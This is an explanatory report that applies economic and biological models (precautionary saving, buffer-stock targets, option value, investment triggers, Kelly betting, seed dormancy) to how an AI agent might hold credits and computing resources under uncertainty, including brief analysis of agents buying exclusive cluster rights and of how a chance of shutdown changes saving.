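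These results assume that the agent has only one place to keep its savings. If it could also use a safe account where credits keep their value, any of the three agents in the table would move its savings there and save 5 again. The choice is harder when the risky store pays more on average. Calcagno and Rossi (2011), in *Portfolio Choice and Precautionary Savings*, report that when highly risk-averse savers can choose their own mix of investments, greater stock risk lowers their saving, which is the reverse of the usual result.

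Selden and Wei (2024), in *Precautionary Saving and Capital Risk*, show instead that greater stock risk raises total saving if and only if an agent's *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* is below 1. This elasticity, which they separate from risk aversion, measures how readily an agent shifts spending between periods when the return on saving changes. In the standard model, it equals 1 divided by relative risk aversion, so highly risk-averse agents should still save more. Their reasoning is convincing. More risk lowers the best return the agent can get from any mix of investments, after allowing for its dislike of risk, and an agent with a low elasticity responds by saving more.

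When an agent can choose between investments, greater risk can still reduce the safe part of its reserve. In one of Selden and Wei's examples, an agent has a relative risk aversion of 8 and an elasticity of about 3.3. It can put money into a safe asset that returns 1 for every 1 invested, or a risky one that returns either 9.1 or 0.9. As the risky asset becomes riskier, the agent moves part of its savings into the safe one but saves less overall. Once the returns have spread beyond about 9.6 and 0.4, the drop in saving outweighs the shift into the safe asset, and safe holdings fall. Measuring only safe holdings would then show a smaller reserve, even though the agent was also moving out of the risky asset.

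### Where an AI agent's curvature would come from

A household's utility curve describes how much it values its consumption. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the corresponding curve relates the credits it spends to the reward it collects. Several factors could determine that curve's shape.

One source of curvature is the reward function. Scoring an agent by the logarithm of its daily output makes it prudent, while scoring it in proportion to output adds no curvature. Another source is diminishing returns from one task to the next, which make an agent risk-averse but not necessarily prudent.

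The agent from the start of this report has 10 credits on Monday and will receive either 5 or 15 on Tuesday. Suppose the first credit it spends each day produces 20 units of value, the second 19, the third 18, and so on. If it saves one credit on Monday, it gives up its tenth task, which is worth 11. On Tuesday, the saved credit would pay for a task worth 15 if the allowance is 5, or a task worth 5 if the allowance is 15. That averages 10, which is less than 11, so the agent saves nothing, just as it would if Tuesday's allowance were certain to be 10.

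Suppose instead that the first credit produces 100 units of value and each further credit produces 20 per cent less than the one before. Monday's tenth task is then worth 13.4, while a credit saved for Tuesday is worth 18.1 on average, so the agent saves one credit. It doesn't save a second, because it would give up a task worth 16.8 for an average gain of 14.5. Whether an unreliable budget makes this agent save therefore depends on whether the values of its tasks fall by equal amounts or by equal percentages. The curve would change again if the agent needed a minimum number of credits to keep running.

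Curvature can also come from the cost of raising more resources. In *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, Carroll and Toche (2009) point out that a firm with a risk-neutral manager may behave like a prudent household if its borrowing costs rise more and more steeply as its cash runs down. An AI agent with a linear reward could have the same reason to save if it had to pay ever higher prices for emergency computing time.

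### Borrowing limits

An agent that can't borrow at all has a similar reason to save. Carroll and Kimball (2001), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, prove that a borrowing limit increases prudence around the level of wealth at which the limit starts to bind. Without borrowing, an agent can't spread a bad day's loss over later days and has to absorb it at once, so it saves in advance to make this less likely.

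The limit has this effect even on a quadratic agent, which otherwise ignores supply risk. Suppose the quadratic agent from the first table has 10 credits on Monday, will receive 5 or 15 on Tuesday, and is certain to receive 10 on Wednesday. If it can borrow against Wednesday's allowance, it saves nothing on Monday. If it can't, it saves 0.71 credits, because a lean Tuesday would leave it with only 5 credits plus its savings. With a certain allowance of 10 on Tuesday, it would save nothing whether or not it could borrow, so the saving comes from the risk and the limit together.

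For a quadratic agent, this happens only when it is uncertain whether the limit will bind. If the agent is rich enough never to need a loan, the limit is irrelevant. If the agent is certain to hit the limit, more risk does not change the average value of a credit.

Adding limits or risks doesn't always strengthen the motive to save, because a new one can hide the effect of an old one. Carroll and Kimball give the example of a retired person who can't borrow against a pension. If the future is certain, the person may plan to spend all their savings and then live on the pension, at which point the borrowing limit binds. If they might face large nursing-home bills, they may save so much that the limit stops mattering. Risks can also reinforce each other. In Kimball's two-period model without borrowing limits, the precautionary premium for two independent supply risks together is greater than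 the sum of their separate premiums for many common utility functions, including the logarithm. Counting the ways in which an agent's environment is unpredictable is therefore a poor way to predict its reserve.

### Reserves with a target

A two-day example can't show whether an agent keeps accumulating. In models with many periods, an impatient agent usually aims for a particular reserve, which economists call a *buffer stock*. An agent is impatient in this sense if it would spend more than it currently earns when its income is certain and it has no borrowing limits. Carroll (2001), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, describes the target as the point where impatience and prudence balance. An agent with more than the target spends its reserve down because impatience is stronger. If the reserve falls below the target, a bad shock would hurt more,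 so prudence is stronger and the agent rebuilds it.

Carroll simulated households with a relative risk aversion of 2, a 4 per cent interest rate and a 0.5 per cent chance each year of earning nothing. On average, they held wealth equal to 0.43 of a year's income if their income grew by 3 per cent a year, and 2.26 years' income if it didn't grow. The income risk was the same in both cases, but households that expected to be richer later were less willing to save now.

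He also examined the effect of credit in a version where the worst shock halved income. Households that couldn't borrow held 0.28 of a year's income on average. When they could borrow up to 0.3 of a year's income, their average wealth fell by almost exactly that amount, to slightly below zero. An unused credit line served the same purpose as savings. For an AI agent, guaranteed access to emergency credits could replace a reserve in the same way.

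Carroll and Toche derive a formula for the target in a simpler model, where the only risk is that income stops for ever. Suppose an agent with log utility receives 1 credit each period, earns no interest and has a discount factor of γ. In each period there is a probability p that the allowance stops permanently, although the agent keeps running. At its target, the agent spends its whole allowance and leaves its reserve, a, untouched. If the allowance stops, the best it can do is to spend a share 1 − γ of its remaining credits in each period. For the target to be optimal, a credit spent now must be worth as much as a credit saved:

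1 = γ[(1 − p) + p/((1 − γ)a)]

Solving for a gives the target reserve:

a = p / [(1 − γ)(p + (1 − γ)/γ)]

| Discount factor γ | Target if p = 1% | Target if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 3.10 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 83 |

The target rises with the risk, but the discount factor, γ, matters at least as much. With γ = 0.9, a fivefold increase in the risk raises the target from under one allowance to about three. With the risk held at 5 per cent, increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the target from three allowances to 83. A chance of shutdown that the agent can't influence lowers the target by reducing the effective γ. A chance of about 11 per cent per period would reduce the effective γ from 0.9 to 0.8, and the target from 3.10 allowances to 0.83.

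Part of the increase with p isn't a response to unpredictability, because an agent whose allowance is more likely to stop is also poorer on average. Carroll and Toche remove this difference by making the allowance grow, while it lasts, just fast enough to keep its expected value unchanged. With γ = 0.9, increasing p from 1 to 5 per cent then raises the target from 0.75 to 2.03 current allowances, compared with 0.83 to 3.10 without the correction. At p = 50 per cent the corrected target falls to 0.74, because the allowance doubles each period it continues, and the agent has less reason to save out of a small allowance now. Carroll and Toche acknowledge that growth can outweigh risk in this way, but they expect greater risk to raise either the target or the rate of saving in most useful versions of the model.

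Saving also depends on how long a change in income lasts. Deaton, in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, found that savings work as a buffer for impatient consumers who can't borrow, provided that one year's income doesn't help predict the next year's. Savings protect spending less well when bad years tend to follow one another. Carroll and Shanker (2025) report in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* that Deaton also showed these consumers end up with no reserve if every shock is permanent. A reserve can carry an AI agent through a temporary budget shortfall, but it can only delay the adjustment to a permanent cut. Agents in two deployments with equally unpredictable budgets could therefore build very different reserves.

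Carroll and Shanker set out how impatient an agent must be to have a target. Roughly, if nothing were uncertain, its spending would have to grow more slowly than its income. With a steady average allowance, no interest and no permanent shocks, any discounting is enough. An agent with γ = 1 doesn't discount, so it fails the condition and the theory no longer guarantees that its reserve will stop growing relative to its income. Permanent shocks make the condition for an individual target stricter. A large population can then have a stable ratio of total reserves to total income even if its members have no individual targets.

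All of these models assume that the agent cannot influence its income, which Kimball calls "manna from heaven". The agent can respond to risk only by spending less of its own allowance, so the models can explain a larger reserve but not an attempt to take resources from others. An agent that could negotiate a steadier allowance, find a second provider or claim a larger share of a common pool might do so instead of saving.

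### When the odds are unknown

So far the agent has known the probabilities. If it instead holds a single belief about what they might be and averages over it, this model uncertainty doesn't change how much it saves in a two-period model, where it has no time to learn. Suppose the log agent thinks the chance of receiving 8 credits rather than 0 is equally likely to be one quarter or three quarters. Its overall chance of receiving 8 is one half, so it saves 4 credits, as it would if it knew the odds were even.

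*Consumption and Saving Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Miao, 2003) studies a more cautious agent, which considers a range of probability distributions and judges each plan by the worst of them. This agent saves more when its income is uncertain, even if its utility is quadratic. In the first example, the quadratic agent saved 3 credits when it expected an average allowance of 4. A cautious quadratic agent that thinks the average could be as low as 3 plans for 3 and saves 3.5.

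In Miao's model, the range of average incomes the agent considers widens in proportion to the standard deviation of income, and so does the extra saving that comes from distrust of the odds. With exponential utility, ordinary precautionary saving is proportional to the variance. Halving the size of the income swings therefore cuts ordinary precautionary saving to a quarter but the extra saving only to a half, so distrust of the odds can account for most of the total precautionary saving when swings are small. The agent plans as if its average income were lower, and a designer could get the same behaviour by making it pessimistic. A standard reinforcement-learning agent that maximises expected return has no such motive to save unless its training teaches it to prepare for the worst case.

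For stock risk, Miao finds the same threshold as Sandmo, a relative risk aversion of 1. An agent that distrusts the odds that its savings will keep their value saves less if it is below this threshold and more if it is above it. With log utility, where relative risk aversion is exactly 1, its distrust doesn't affect how much it saves.

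## Keeping resources flexible under uncertainty

The models of saving treat credits as a single resource and describe how much an agent keeps. An agent that doesn't know which kind of resource its work will need also has to decide what to hold, and when to convert general credits into a specific resource. Economists analyse both decisions in terms of *option value*, the value of being able to choose later, after learning more.

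### A specialised tool or a general resource

Suppose an agent has one credit today, and tomorrow's work will be either images or data. It can buy an image tool, which yields 10 if the work is images and nothing if it is data, or a data tool, which does the reverse. It can also keep the credit and convert it tomorrow, after seeing the work. Late conversion is inefficient, so the credit yields only 7 whichever kind of work arrives.

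If p is the probability of the likelier kind of work, the matching tool pays 10p on average, while the credit is always worth 7. The tool is therefore worth 9 when p is 90 per cent and 5 at even odds, and the agent should keep the credit whenever neither kind of work is more than 70 per cent likely. Need risk makes the credit attractive only by lowering the tools' average payoff. Because the comparison uses plain averages, the agent needs neither risk aversion nor prudence to prefer the credit. A tool that always paid 5 would also lose to the credit, so a preference for credits could come from poor tools as easily as from unpredictable work.

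The credit's advantage disappears if the agent has to convert it before finding out what the work is. With even odds of guessing right, it would earn 3.5 on average, against 5 for a tool. Flexibility is worth having only if the agent learns something before it commits, though an imperfect forecast can be enough. If a forecast arrives overnight and is right with probability a, the credit is worth 7a, which is more than the tool if a is above about 71 per cent. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive, and use the idea to explain why people hold liquid assets such as cash. If conversion takes a day and tasks arrive with an hour's notice, an agent has little reason to hold general credits, however unpredictable the tasks are.

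The value of flexibility also has an upper limit. A perfect forecast today would let the agent buy the right tool and earn 10 instead of 5, so the forecast is worth 5. Keeping the credit gains only 2, and even free conversion would gain no more than 5. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that the value of information similarly limits the value of flexibility when the choice is between developing a piece of land completely and leaving it undeveloped.

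Stock risk weakens the case for holding credits. If the provider might cancel the credit overnight but not a purchased tool, the agent at even odds should buy the tool once the chance of cancellation exceeds two in seven.

So far the agent has had only one credit to spend or keep, and uncertainty has changed only the form of its wealth. Now suppose it must produce 70 units of value tomorrow, whatever the work turns out to be, and can buy as many tools or keep as many credits as it needs. If it knows the work, it needs 7 tools. If it doesn't, it can keep 10 credits or buy 7 tools of each kind, 14 in all. Uncertainty increases its total holdings, but by less if it can keep credits, which are a general resource. An operator who stopped the agent from keeping credits to limit its reserve would push it towards holding 14 tools instead.

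Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave a general account of why an agent might want access to both tools. He considered a person who first picks a menu and later picks one item from it. Someone who knows they will want fish gains nothing from a menu that also has steak, but someone with a preference for flexibility may strictly prefer the menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone. Kreps showed that such a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. This differs from POWER, where the average over goals represents an observer's uncertainty about the agent. Kreps later reinterpreted his analysis as a model of contingencies that the person can't foresee. On that reading, an agent could have reason to keep its options open without being able to list what might go wrong. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective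 State Space*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, extends the 1979 analysis.

### Irreversible commitments and the value of waiting

An agent that buys the wrong tool can't turn it back into credits. Few purchases are completely reversible. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel and so loses its resale value just when its owner would want to sell. Even office equipment, which any firm can use, resells for well below its purchase price.

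The economics of irreversible choices began largely with environmental problems. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a wilderness that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. They found that the chance of learning what the wilderness is worth is an extra reason to preserve it for now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with average values will make irreversible decisions too often.

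This extra value is called *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn are all present.

Pindyck shows how the calculation works with a widget factory. The factory costs $800, can't be resold, and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. A firm that builds now can expect revenue worth $1,100 today, which leaves a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is worth $386 today, so it should wait even though building now is profitable.

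The factory example can also isolate the effect of risk, because we can change the size of the price swing while keeping the average price at $100. Building now is worth $300 whatever the swing. If the swing is less than about $27, waiting is worth $273, because the firm would build next year at either price and waiting only delays it. With larger swings, the firm would not build at the low price, so waiting becomes more valuable as the swing grows. Waiting is worth more than building now once the swing exceeds about $33. A moderate increase in unpredictability therefore may not change the firm's decision.

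These figures also show the difference between two quantities that people often confuse. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning to an agent that waits, whereas the option value in the investment literature is the net value of waiting. With swings of $50, learning is worth $386 − $273 = $113 to a firm that waits, in whole dollars. Waiting itself costs $27, so the net gain is $86. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the corresponding rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

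Only the bad outcome affects the firm's timing. If the high price were $1,000 instead of $150, both plans would gain equally, because the firm would own a factory under either plan when the price rose, and waiting would still be better by $86. If the low price were $70 instead of $50, building now would be slightly better. An agent deciding whether to commit its credits should likewise care much more about how badly the commitment could turn out than about how well.

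### The investment trigger

In most deployments, conditions keep changing and there is no date on which all the uncertainty goes away. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analysed this case in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* helped to make the result standard. The firm can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost at any time to get a project whose value moves up and down at random. It should pay when the project's value first reaches a trigger:

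V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

V* is the trigger, I is the cost of the project, and r is the risk-free interest rate. The payout rate, δ (delta), is the yearly income, as a share of the project's value, that the firm gives up by waiting. The volatility, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. β (beta) is calculated from r, δ and σ. It falls towards 1 as volatility rises, which raises the trigger.

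The table sets both r and δ to 4 per cent. For a risk-neutral firm, this means the project's value has no expected growth, so a higher σ makes its future value more spread out without changing the average. The last two columns describe a project whose value today equals its cost.

| Volatility σ | β | Trigger, as a multiple of cost | Value of the opportunity, as a share of cost | Chance of investing within ten years |
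|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 22% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 0.45 | 14% |

At a volatility of 20 per cent, a firm shouldn't spend $1 million on a project until the project is worth $2 million, even if the firm isn't risk-averse. If it followed the usual textbook rule and invested as soon as value exceeded cost, it would commit far too early.

The rise in the trigger overstates how much longer the firm waits, because a more volatile project's value also moves faster and is more likely to reach any given high level. Between the first and last rows, the required profit grows more than sixfold, from 0.42 to 2.73 times the cost, while the chance of investing within ten years falls by only about a third. *On the investment-uncertainty relationship* (2020) avoids this problem by measuring the expected time until the firm invests.

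Waiting is also less attractive when it means giving up more. Doubling the payout rate to 8 per cent lowers the trigger at 20 per cent volatility from 2 to 1.39. A 4 per cent yearly chance that a rival takes the opportunity lowers it from 2 to 1.64. Pindyck notes that firms sometimes have to invest quickly to pre-empt competitors, and an agent sharing a pool of computing time with other agents might have to act quickly for the same reason.

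### What waiting does to an agent's holdings

An agent that follows the trigger rule will have more unspent credits on a given day in an uncertain environment than in a calmer one. In the factory example, the firm still has its $800 a year later, and has given up $27 to keep it. That fits the definition of stockpiling used here, but the rule predicts only that an agent will wait longer to commit what it has, not that it will try to acquire more.

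In the trigger model, the firm can raise money whenever it decides to invest, so it doesn't need a reserve. A firm with a dependable lender could wait with an empty account. Stokey (2016), in *Wait and see*, includes cash. Her investors can store both projects and liquid assets, and she defines waiting as having a stock of each. She finds that the best response to uncertainty about future policy always involves some delay. Her result depends on each project being available to only one investor, or nearly so, because that investor can then count on the project still being there later.

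Uncertainty can reduce the amount of specialised resources an agent acquires. In *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (Pindyck, 1986), greater uncertainty makes each unit of a firm's capacity worth more, because the firm can leave it idle in bad times. But the firm should hold less capacity, because buying a unit now gives up the option to buy it later, and uncertainty raises the value of that option even more.

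This theory does give an agent one reason to acquire resources. Uncertainty makes an opportunity more valuable (from 0.13 to 0.45 of the project's cost in the table), so the agent should be willing to pay more for it. Pindyck thinks this explains the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. An AI agent in a volatile market for computing time might similarly pay for the exclusive right to use a cluster that it may never need, which would keep other agents off it. The agent would then have more control over resources that others want, but fewer credits.

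### When uncertainty speeds up commitment

Uncertainty can also make an agent commit more, or sooner. Hartman (1972), in *The effects of price and cost uncertainty on investment*, and Abel (1983), in *Optimal Investment Under Uncertainty*, found this for competitive firms that can adjust some inputs after learning their product's price.

Suppose an agent owns a server and can buy hours of data labelling at 1 credit each. With h hours of labelling, the server produces √h units of output. If a unit sells for 4 credits, the agent does best by buying 4 hours and selling 2 units, for a profit of 4. If the price is instead equally likely to be 2 or 6, the agent buys 1 hour when the price is low and 9 when it is high, for a profit of 1 or 9. The average price is still 4, but the average profit rises to 5. Each server is now worth more, so the agent should buy more servers.

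Economists call this profit *convex* in price because it rises more when the price goes up than it falls when the price goes down. The agent benefits from price swings because it can choose its labelling hours after seeing the price. Flexibility in one input therefore makes the agent more willing to commit to another. Since computing power is useful for many tasks, this result comes closer than the investment trigger to the claim that unpredictability makes agents acquire general-purpose resources.

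*On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Caballero, 1991) explains when each prediction applies. If a firm sells in a nearly perfectly competitive market and doubling its inputs doubles its output, uncertainty raises investment even when the investment is irreversible. Buying a machine today doesn't make tomorrow's machine less profitable, so the firm has no reason to wait. If expansion lowers the price the firm can charge, or brings diminishing returns, a firm that buys a machine today may later have too many. When shedding machines also costs more than adding them, uncertainty can reduce investment. In Caballero's simulations with a price 1.67 times marginal cost, the relationship became more negative as the cost of shrinking rose from 1 to 50 times the cost of growing.

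An agent that does its most valuable tasks first has diminishing returns, which favours holding back on investment. An agent that sells standard computing services in a large market is closer to Hartman and Abel's firm. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) finds that uncertainty reduces investment among American manufacturing firms, and it finds no sign of the convexity effect.

A delay between committing to a resource and benefiting from it can also reverse the usual advice to wait. Suppose a cluster costs 2 credits to set up and 10 to run for a month, and next month's work is equally likely to be worth 4 or 16. The work can't be postponed. If set-up is instant, the agent should wait to see the work and set up the cluster only if it is worth 16, which gains 2 credits on average. Setting up now would gain only 1. But if set-up takes a month, an agent that waits will gain nothing,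 so it should start now. If the work were certain to be worth 10, the agent shouldn't set up the cluster at all. Uncertainty leads to early commitment here because the agent can leave the cluster idle in a bad month, but can profit from a good month only if the cluster is ready.

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange studied this effect in their 1996 paper *Investment Lags*. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solves a modified version of their model and finds that uncertainty reduces investment if the lag is short. If the lag is long enough, more uncertainty first raises investment and then lowers it, and longer lags widen the range of uncertainty over which investment rises. Majd and Pindyck consider projects where the firm can adjust its spending throughout construction, and find that uncertainty then reduces investment more, because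 each stage is a separate commitment that the firm can put off.

All the arguments for waiting assume that the information arrives whether or not the agent acts, but sometimes the agent can learn only by trying. Suppose a tool costs 6 credits a month and the agent needs it for two months at most. If the tool is certain to produce 5 credits of value a month, the agent should never buy it. Now suppose the tool is equally likely to produce 10 credits every month or nothing at all. The first month loses 1 credit on average, but it shows the agent whether the tool is good. Half the time it is, and the agent keeps it and gains 4 credits in the second month. Otherwise, the agent stops paying for it. Trying the tool therefore gains 1 credit on average over the two months.

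An agent that distrusts its own estimates of the odds may also commit early. Delaney writes in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* that researchers have widely found that such distrust lowers the investment threshold. The benefit of waiting is the chance of good news, and an agent that plans for the worst case gives that chance little weight. Delaney finds that a delay before the project starts operating can reverse the effect if the distrust is strong enough, so that the agent keeps its resources for longer.

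## Bet-hedging and the risk of running out

So far we have assumed that an agent's results add up from one day to the next. For some agents, such as a trading agent that reinvests its profits, each result instead multiplies what the last one left. One very bad result can then undo any number of good ones, so an agent that wants only to grow may do better by keeping some of its resources in reserve. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*, which means accepting a lower average return in exchange for less variation because growth compounds.

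### Why growth follows the geometric mean

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an agent starts with 100 credits and stakes some fraction of them on each toss of a fair coin. Heads pays 50 per cent of the stake and tails costs 40 per cent of it. An agent that stakes everything gains 5 per cent per toss on average. After two tosses, it is equally likely to have 225, 90, 90 or 36 credits. The average is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are below the starting 100.

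Over a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the credits of an agent that stakes everything by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The square root of 0.9, about 0.95, is the *geometric mean* of the two growth factors, the constant factor that would give the same result if it applied every round. A typical agent that stakes everything therefore loses about 5 per cent per toss and ends up with almost nothing. The ordinary average stays above 1 only because a few very lucky agents become very rich. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) calculates that credits grow fastest in the long run, by about 0.6 per cent per toss, when an agent stakes a quarter of them and keeps the rest out of the game.

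Kelly (1956) had already worked out the general rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He imagined a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire and bets on them at even money. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected capital, but if he never stops, he will go broke with probability one. If the tips are right with probability q, his capital grows fastest when he bets a share 2q − 1 of it, which is half if they are right three times in four and a fifth if they are right three times in five. This rule maximises the expected logarithm of his capital. Kelly used the logarithm because it turns repeated multiplication into addition, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. He insisted that the reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money.

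Kelly also described two cases where the rule doesn't apply. If the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. And if his wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on whatever pays most on average. An AI agent with a new allowance each day is in much the same position if today's results don't increase tomorrow's budget, because compounding then gives it no reason to hold anything back.

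### Seeds that wait

A less reliable wire makes the gambler's bets worse on average as well as riskier, so Kelly's example can't isolate the effect of risk, but a model from biology can. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) derives the share of an annual plant's seeds that should germinate each year while the rest stay dormant in the soil.

Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give a simple version. A good year comes with probability p. A seed that germinates yields Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability V. If a share q of the seeds germinates, the long-run growth rate is

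p ln[(1 − q)V + qY] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − q)V]

This is highest when q = (pY − V)/(Y − V), provided that pY is greater than V.

If stored seeds always survive (V = 1) and a planted seed yields 2/p in a good year, the average yield per planted seed is 2 for any p, so lowering p is a mean-preserving spread. The best share to store is then (2 − 2p)/(2 − p).

| Chance of a good year, p | Yield in a good year | Share stored | Long-run growth per year |
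|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 1/3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2/3 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 6/7 | 6% |

At p = 0.5, a plant with 90 seeds should store 60 and let 30 germinate. A good year leaves it with 60 + 120 = 180 seeds and a bad year with 60. After one of each, in either order, it has 120.

An agent that maximised the expected total would plant everything in every row, because a planted seed becomes two on average and a stored seed remains one. At p = 0.5, after ten years it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of having about a million seeds for each one it started with, and would otherwise have none. Rees (1994) similarly points out that a plant type with no dormancy has the highest average growth but dies out the first year that reproduction fails.

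The table shows the stored share rising with risk, but the number of stored seeds can fall. Starting with 90 seeds, a plant that gets eight good years in ten at p = 0.8 ends up with 2,560 and stores 853 of them. One that gets five good years in ten at p = 0.5 ends up with 379 and stores 253. Someone who counted only stored seeds would find less stockpiling in the riskier environment.

Losses in storage only modestly reduce the best share of seeds to store. If half of all dormant seeds rot each year, the best share at p = 0.5 falls from 2/3 to 4/7, though the population then shrinks in the long run whatever share it stores.

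The plant hedges in this way because it can't foresee whether a year will be good or bad. With a perfect forecast at p = 0.5, it would germinate all its seeds before a good year and store them all before a bad one, and in the long run its numbers would double each year instead of growing by 15 per cent. Partial information helps too. Law and Xue simulated an environment in which bad spells lasted about five years, and found that the population grew faster if a seed's chance of germinating depended on its age, which is a clue to how much of the bad spell has passed. When each year was independent of the last, age didn't help, and it was best for a constant share of seeds to germinate.

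### Which AI agents would hedge

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't optimise for long-run growth. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained on the coin game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, learned a strategy that lost less than staking everything would have, but they still finished with less than they started with.

Researchers have described three ways to train an agent for growth. The first learns from data how to transform the agent's returns, much as Kelly's logarithm does, and rewards the agent for increases in the transformed figure. The second, from *Beyond expected value* (2025), estimates the growth rate directly from the rewards along a single run, so that a designer can combine it with the usual objective. The third makes the agent face the same choice many times within a single training episode, so that gains and losses compound during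 training. All three improved on standard training in the coin game. Researchers have tried them only in fairly simple environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart, so agents deliberately built to hedge are still mostly laboratory examples.

Whether designers should want this is a separate question. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that maximising the geometric mean return is optimal only for investors with logarithmic utility. Kelly would reply that his gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who always stakes some other fixed share, and stays ahead. I don't think these claims conflict, because Kelly's is about a game that never ends, while the paper's is about what someone wants from a game that may stop.

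The argument for hedging is stronger when many copies of an agent compete and an operator keeps the successful ones, but it still depends on whether the copies face the same shocks. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, show that natural selection produces risk aversion if the same shocks hit everyone in a generation, and risk neutrality if each individual's risks are independent. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* explains that a population with independent risks is already diversified, so every member can take the individually best action without endangering the whole population. If each seed at p = 0.5 had its own weather, a million planted seeds would become about two million almost every year, and storing any would only slow the population's growth.

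Most real risks lie in between. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, calculate how much more a shared catastrophe matters to selection than the same average number of separate deaths. A catastrophe that kills a share k of a gene's carriers matters −ln(1 − k)/k times as much, which is 1.05 times when it kills 10 per cent and 1.53 times when it kills 60 per cent. By the same reasoning, selection among copies of an AI agent would favour much more caution about an outage at their shared cloud provider than about faults that strike one copy at a time.

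Which strategy is favoured also depends on how the operator selects agents. Suppose 1,024 copies each start with one credit and face the seed problem at p = 0.5 for ten rounds, with independent outcomes. If they all stake everything, on average one copy survives, with about a million credits. If they all hedge, every copy survives, but together they have only about 18,000 credits on average. An operator who keeps whichever agents are still running will therefore end up with hedgers, while one who hands out new copies in proportion to credits earned will favour agents that stake everything.

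Kelly's rule gives fast long-run growth, but Tal and Tran (2020) point out in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* that it can also lead to huge temporary losses, which could wipe out a small population. Many gamblers stake less than the Kelly amount, partly because they can only estimate the odds and so risk betting too much. When two lineages compete over a limited time, however, the rule remains the equilibrium strategy if the risk of extinction is low.

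Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 individuals over 100 generations. In one set of runs, they fixed the geometric mean growth factor at 0.95, so the populations tended to shrink, and found that more of them survived when growth was more variable. Variation gives a declining population its only chance of a lucky recovery, and the same can be true of an agent whose credits are running out.

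Holding a reserve also doesn't prove bet-hedging. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes hedging across generations from the energy reserves an animal carries to survive within its own lifetime. Biologists usually explain those reserves by their effect on ordinary average fitness.

### Two kinds of termination

An agent may stop running because its reserve is empty or for reasons unrelated to the reserve. These two termination risks can have opposite effects on how much the agent saves.

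An agent with logarithmic utility has 10 credits to spend over Monday and Tuesday and will receive no more. If it is certain to run on both days, it saves 5 for Tuesday. If the operator will toss a coin on Monday night to decide whether to shut it down, a saved credit has only a 50% chance of being useful, and the agent saves 3.33, as it would with a discount factor of one half.

Most of this comes from the agent's shorter expected life. A fair control is an agent that is certain to run for exactly half of Tuesday. It would save 3.33 credits with any utility function that has diminishing returns, because it would spread its credits evenly over a day and a half. The log agent facing the coin toss also saves 3.33, so the unpredictability makes no difference to it. The coin toss raises saving to 4.14 with utility −1/c and lowers it to 2 with √c. Unpredictability increases saving when relative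 risk aversion is above 1 and reduces it when relative risk aversion is below 1, which is the same threshold as for stock risk.

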